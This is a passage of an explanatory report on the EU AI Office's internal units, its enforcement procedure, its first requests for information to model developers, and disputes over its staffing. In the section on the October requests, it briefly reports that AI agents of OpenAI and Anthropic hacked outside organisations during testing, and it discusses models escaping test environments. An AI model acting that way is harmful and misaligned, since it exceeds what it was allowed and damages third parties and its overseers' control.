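| A2, Regulation and Compliance | Coordinates the application and enforcement of the AI Act with member states, and contributes to investigations and sanctions |
| A3, AI Safety | Identifies the systemic risks of very capable general-purpose models, ways to reduce them, and methods for testing the models |
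| A4, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Oversees the EU's AI strategy, encourages companies to use AI, and supports regulatory sandboxes |
| A5, AI for Societal Good | Runs international projects on beneficial uses of AI, such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis |
| A6, AI in Health and Life Sciences | Handles policy and investment for digital health technologies |

### Where A2 meets the other units

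In a May 2025 vacancy notice for a team leader in A2, the European Commission (2025) described the unit's work in more detail than in the 2024 announcement and confirmed that A2 provides the secretariat of the AI Board. The unit also manages a service desk that helps companies comply with the Act, and the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for companies that want to prepare for the Act early. Together with the director, it coordinates the staff and budget of the whole Office, which is unusual for a legal unit.

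The most important boundary is between Regulation and Compliance (A2) and AI Safety (A3). In the 2024 descriptions, A2 deals with legal compliance and A3 with technical evaluation. But in a recruitment notice from late 2024, the Commission also described A3 as "implementing rules on general-purpose AI models", which sounds like A2's job. The overlap is explicit in the 2025 notice, where A2 enforces those rules "together with" A3. There is also some overlap in expertise, since the team leader in A2 supervises technical experts as well as lawyers, though they work on high-risk AI systems and not on general-purpose models.

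A2 and A4 both work on regulatory sandboxes. A2 coordinates the preparation of implementing acts, but for the one on sandboxes, presumably A4 supplied the practical knowledge and A2 checked that the text fitted the rest of the Act.

International work is spread more widely. A5 has its projects on beneficial uses, the adviser for international affairs covers it for the whole Office, and A2 contributes to the work of the OECD and the Council of Europe. The EU is also a member of the international network of bodies that test advanced models, and A3 would be the obvious unit to take part.

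### A suspected breach, step by step

Suppose a software company builds its products on an advanced model and suspects that the developer never carried out the risk assessments required for models with systemic risk. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains most of the legal steps that could follow. The unit named at each step below is inferred from published descriptions, not from an internal procedure.

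1. The complaint or alert. The software company, or a whistleblower at the developer, could use one of the Office's complaint channels. The case could also start with an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office and national authorities. A3 is better placed to judge a technical alert, and A2 to judge a complaint about missing documents.
2. The request for information (Article 91). The Office can require the developer to hand over technical documentation, test results and other evidence of compliance. A2's lawyers would probably make sure that the request has a proper legal basis, while A3's specialists would write the technical questions and read the answers.
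3. The evaluation (Article 92). If the information is insufficient, or the Panel has warned of a systemic risk, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through a programming interface or to the source code. This is A3's work more clearly than any other step. A2 would still have a part, because the Office must consult the AI Board first and A2 runs the Board's secretariat.
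4. Corrective measures (Article 93). The Commission can require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter, much as it does in competition cases. Both units would be needed here, A3 to judge whether a proposed safeguard would work and A2 to turn it into an enforceable obligation.
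5. The fine (Article 101). For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the 3% maximum is €600 million. For one with €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so the alternative maximum of €15 million would apply. A2 is the likely lead in preparing the College's decision, because the 2024 announcement gives it a part in administering sanctions.

A case need not go through every step. If a developer ignores a request or refuses access to its model, the Commission can fine it for that alone.

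Officials from both units probably work on the same case from the beginning. In a July 2026 notice for a legal officer in A2, the European Commission (2026) listed compliance assessments, procedural advice and investigations in "multidisciplinary case teams". A larger call from the same month, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), puts technology specialists in such teams too. It also includes posts for paralegals, who would manage case files, and for operations specialists, who would sort incoming messages and track contacts with providers. Recruits would go to A2 or A3 depending on their strengths and the Office's needs. The division between law and technology is therefore a good guide to who does which part of a case, but not to who leads it, because neither notice assigns leadership of the case teams to a particular unit.

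### The first requests for information

The Office first requested information under Article 91 on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Other accounts give 29 August, but that is too late. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, is an interview in which Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had already discussed the requests.

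Virkkunen described two groups of requests. The first went to some developers of the most advanced models, whom she did not name. The Commission asked how they protect their models from theft, by people or by AI, and how they secure their physical infrastructure. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The second group concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

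According to Mätzler, the document was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties under Article 55. The title resembles a term from EU competition law, where the Commission can start with a simple request and follow it with a binding decision if the company does not answer. Euractiv describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, where a company that does not answer receives a second request and may then be fined.

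Before the powers began, Christoph said the Office could start by questioning every signatory of the code of practice for general-purpose models as a routine check, or wait for a specific failure. It chose something in between. Virkkunen said some providers received no request about security because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. The copyright requests followed a visible gap in compliance. This looks like a sensible use of limited staff, though outsiders cannot check whether the companies spared a formal request had given satisfactory answers.

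The names of two recipients became public in October. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that Brussels was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the summer's incidents, in which the companies' AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, adds that the companies had voluntarily provided documents, which the Office found insufficient.

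It is unclear whether these were new requests. The subjects Virkkunen mentioned in October (security, external evaluation and monitoring of use) are the same as those in August, so the two companies may have been among the first recipients.

The two companies may first defend themselves on legal grounds. The Act exempts research, testing and development, and Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it clearly does not cover incidents during testing. A Commission official replied, anonymously, that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. If the units divide the work as published, A2's lawyers would handle the legal argument and A3 would establish what the models did. Bot Mutiny noted that, as of mid-October, Euronews had reported no finding that either company broke the law.

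That is early compared with similar laws. Christoph points out that under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### National authorities and the Digital Services Act teams

National authorities share the supervision of AI systems with the Office, but not that of general-purpose models. Which authority supervises a system depends mostly on who built it and where it runs. The Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor divide enforcement of the transparency rules and the bans in the same way. The Office's complaint tool accepts only complaints about providers it supervises, so a member of the public who reports a misleading chatbot has to know who made it.

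A2 is the main link to the national authorities. The team leader described in the 2025 notice leads several of the AI Board's subgroups, including those for market surveillance authorities and for standards. The 2026 recruitment call also mentions joint investigations with member states.

National authorities may be the weaker point. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高. When enforcement began, the Commission said that enforcement would depend partly on whether member states designated and funded their authorities properly. A2 can write guidelines for uniform application, but it has little to coordinate in a country without a working authority.

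The other boundary is inside DG CNECT, with the teams that enforce the Digital Services Act. It has become a practical problem with ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated a very large online search engine. OpenAI now has duties under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act for the same product. The AI Office supervises the underlying model, and it also supervises ChatGPT as an AI system because OpenAI built both. The Digital Services Act teams examine the risks of the service to its users and to society.

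*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a proposal for dividing this work by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface. In her view, the Digital Services Act should be the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, such as those to elections, minors and fundamental rights. The AI Act is still necessary because the Digital Services Act does not regulate how developers build and train models. OpenAI's documentation under the AI Act could inform ChatGPT's risk assessment as a search engine, but not replace it. Böswald thinks the main gap is institutional, and recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix.

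Such a matrix would be useful even if it only listed each risk and the team responsible for it. For example, a teenager's harmful conversation with ChatGPT could result from the model's training, the app's design, or both, so without an agreed list each team could leave the case to the other.

### How many people work on this?

Early in 2024 the plan was for about 100 staff. By May the Commission had raised it to more than 140, according to BABL AI's *European Commission Establishes AI Office to Lead in Safe and Trustworthy AI*. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2024) gave the end of 2025 as the date for reaching about 140.

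The Office grew more slowly at first than these plans suggest. Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, counted about 85 staff in December 2024, of whom only about 30 worked specifically on the AI Act. According to Transformer, the Office had more than 125 staff by autumn 2025 and hoped to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. In mid-2026, Agence Europe reported, Virkkunen told Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in AI Safety. By then the Office had met its 2024 target but had probably missed the more ambitious one. The Commission's web page, updated in May 2026, still gave "more than 125", which was probably out of date.

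The press also gives a lower number for AI Safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 in late July. The small difference from Virkkunen's figure could come from the date or from who counts as staff. The headline is more misleading than the number because it presents AI Safety as the whole enforcement team and leaves out A2.

The Commission's web page, Virkkunen's reply as reported, and the recruitment notices give no official staff figure for A2. The totals give only a loose upper limit: if about 40 of some 140 people work in AI Safety, about 100 are left for the other five units, the director and the advisers. Voss's figure of 30 people in late 2024 presumably included staff of both A2 and A3, so A2 was probably well below 30 at that time. Its present size matters because much of the new work on AI systems is legal, and the AI Safety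 figure does not show whether A2 has grown with that work.

The Office is due to get more staff, though perhaps later than the news suggested. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the Commission was adding 38 people to the Office to monitor AI companies. The July recruitment call mentions about 40 contract posts, mainly in A2 and A3, to be filled during 2027 and subject to the budget. The numbers are similar, so these may be largely the same posts. If they are, most of the new team was not yet in place when enforcement began.

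### The dispute over capacity

Axel Voss, a German MEP who worked on the AI Act, has been the most persistent critic. In December 2024 he demanded more than 200 people in A2 and A3 alone by the end of 2025, and pointed out that Virkkunen had promised a team of that size for the Digital Services Act. The two units cannot have reached his target, because the whole Office had only a little over 140 people in mid-2026. After the summer's hacking incidents, Voss also criticised enforcement as "not on the level" he wanted and the Commission's working methods as unsuited to such a fast-moving technology, according to Uuk's summary of a Politico report.

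Others have reached similar conclusions. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Transformer compared the Office with the UK's AI Security Institute, which had about 250 employees in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. The institute doesn't enforce a law, so all else equal it should need fewer people than the Office. It also started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the Office. The institute can hire people of nearly any nationality, while the Commission requires EU citizenship. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the institute in 2025.

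Virkkunen has replied mainly by pointing to the staff's expertise and the Office's activity. She told Parliament that most of the staff in AI Safety have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency also supports DG CNECT. In October she said that the Office had begun to enforce the rules and was ready to take all necessary steps. The Office did act quickly, sending dozens of requests in August, within a month of gaining its powers.

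However, her answers do not resolve Voss's objection about staff numbers. Sending a questionnaire takes far less work than testing a model or defending a fine in court. Outside experts can help with the testing but not with most of the legal work. The present staff can probably handle a few serious cases at once, but running several evaluations at the same time while also taking on the new supervision of AI systems would be much harder.

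The terms of the new jobs may add to the difficulty. Recruits under the July call start on one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to at most six years. A case against the provider of an AI system could outlast these contracts, since the time limit for a fine can extend to ten years.
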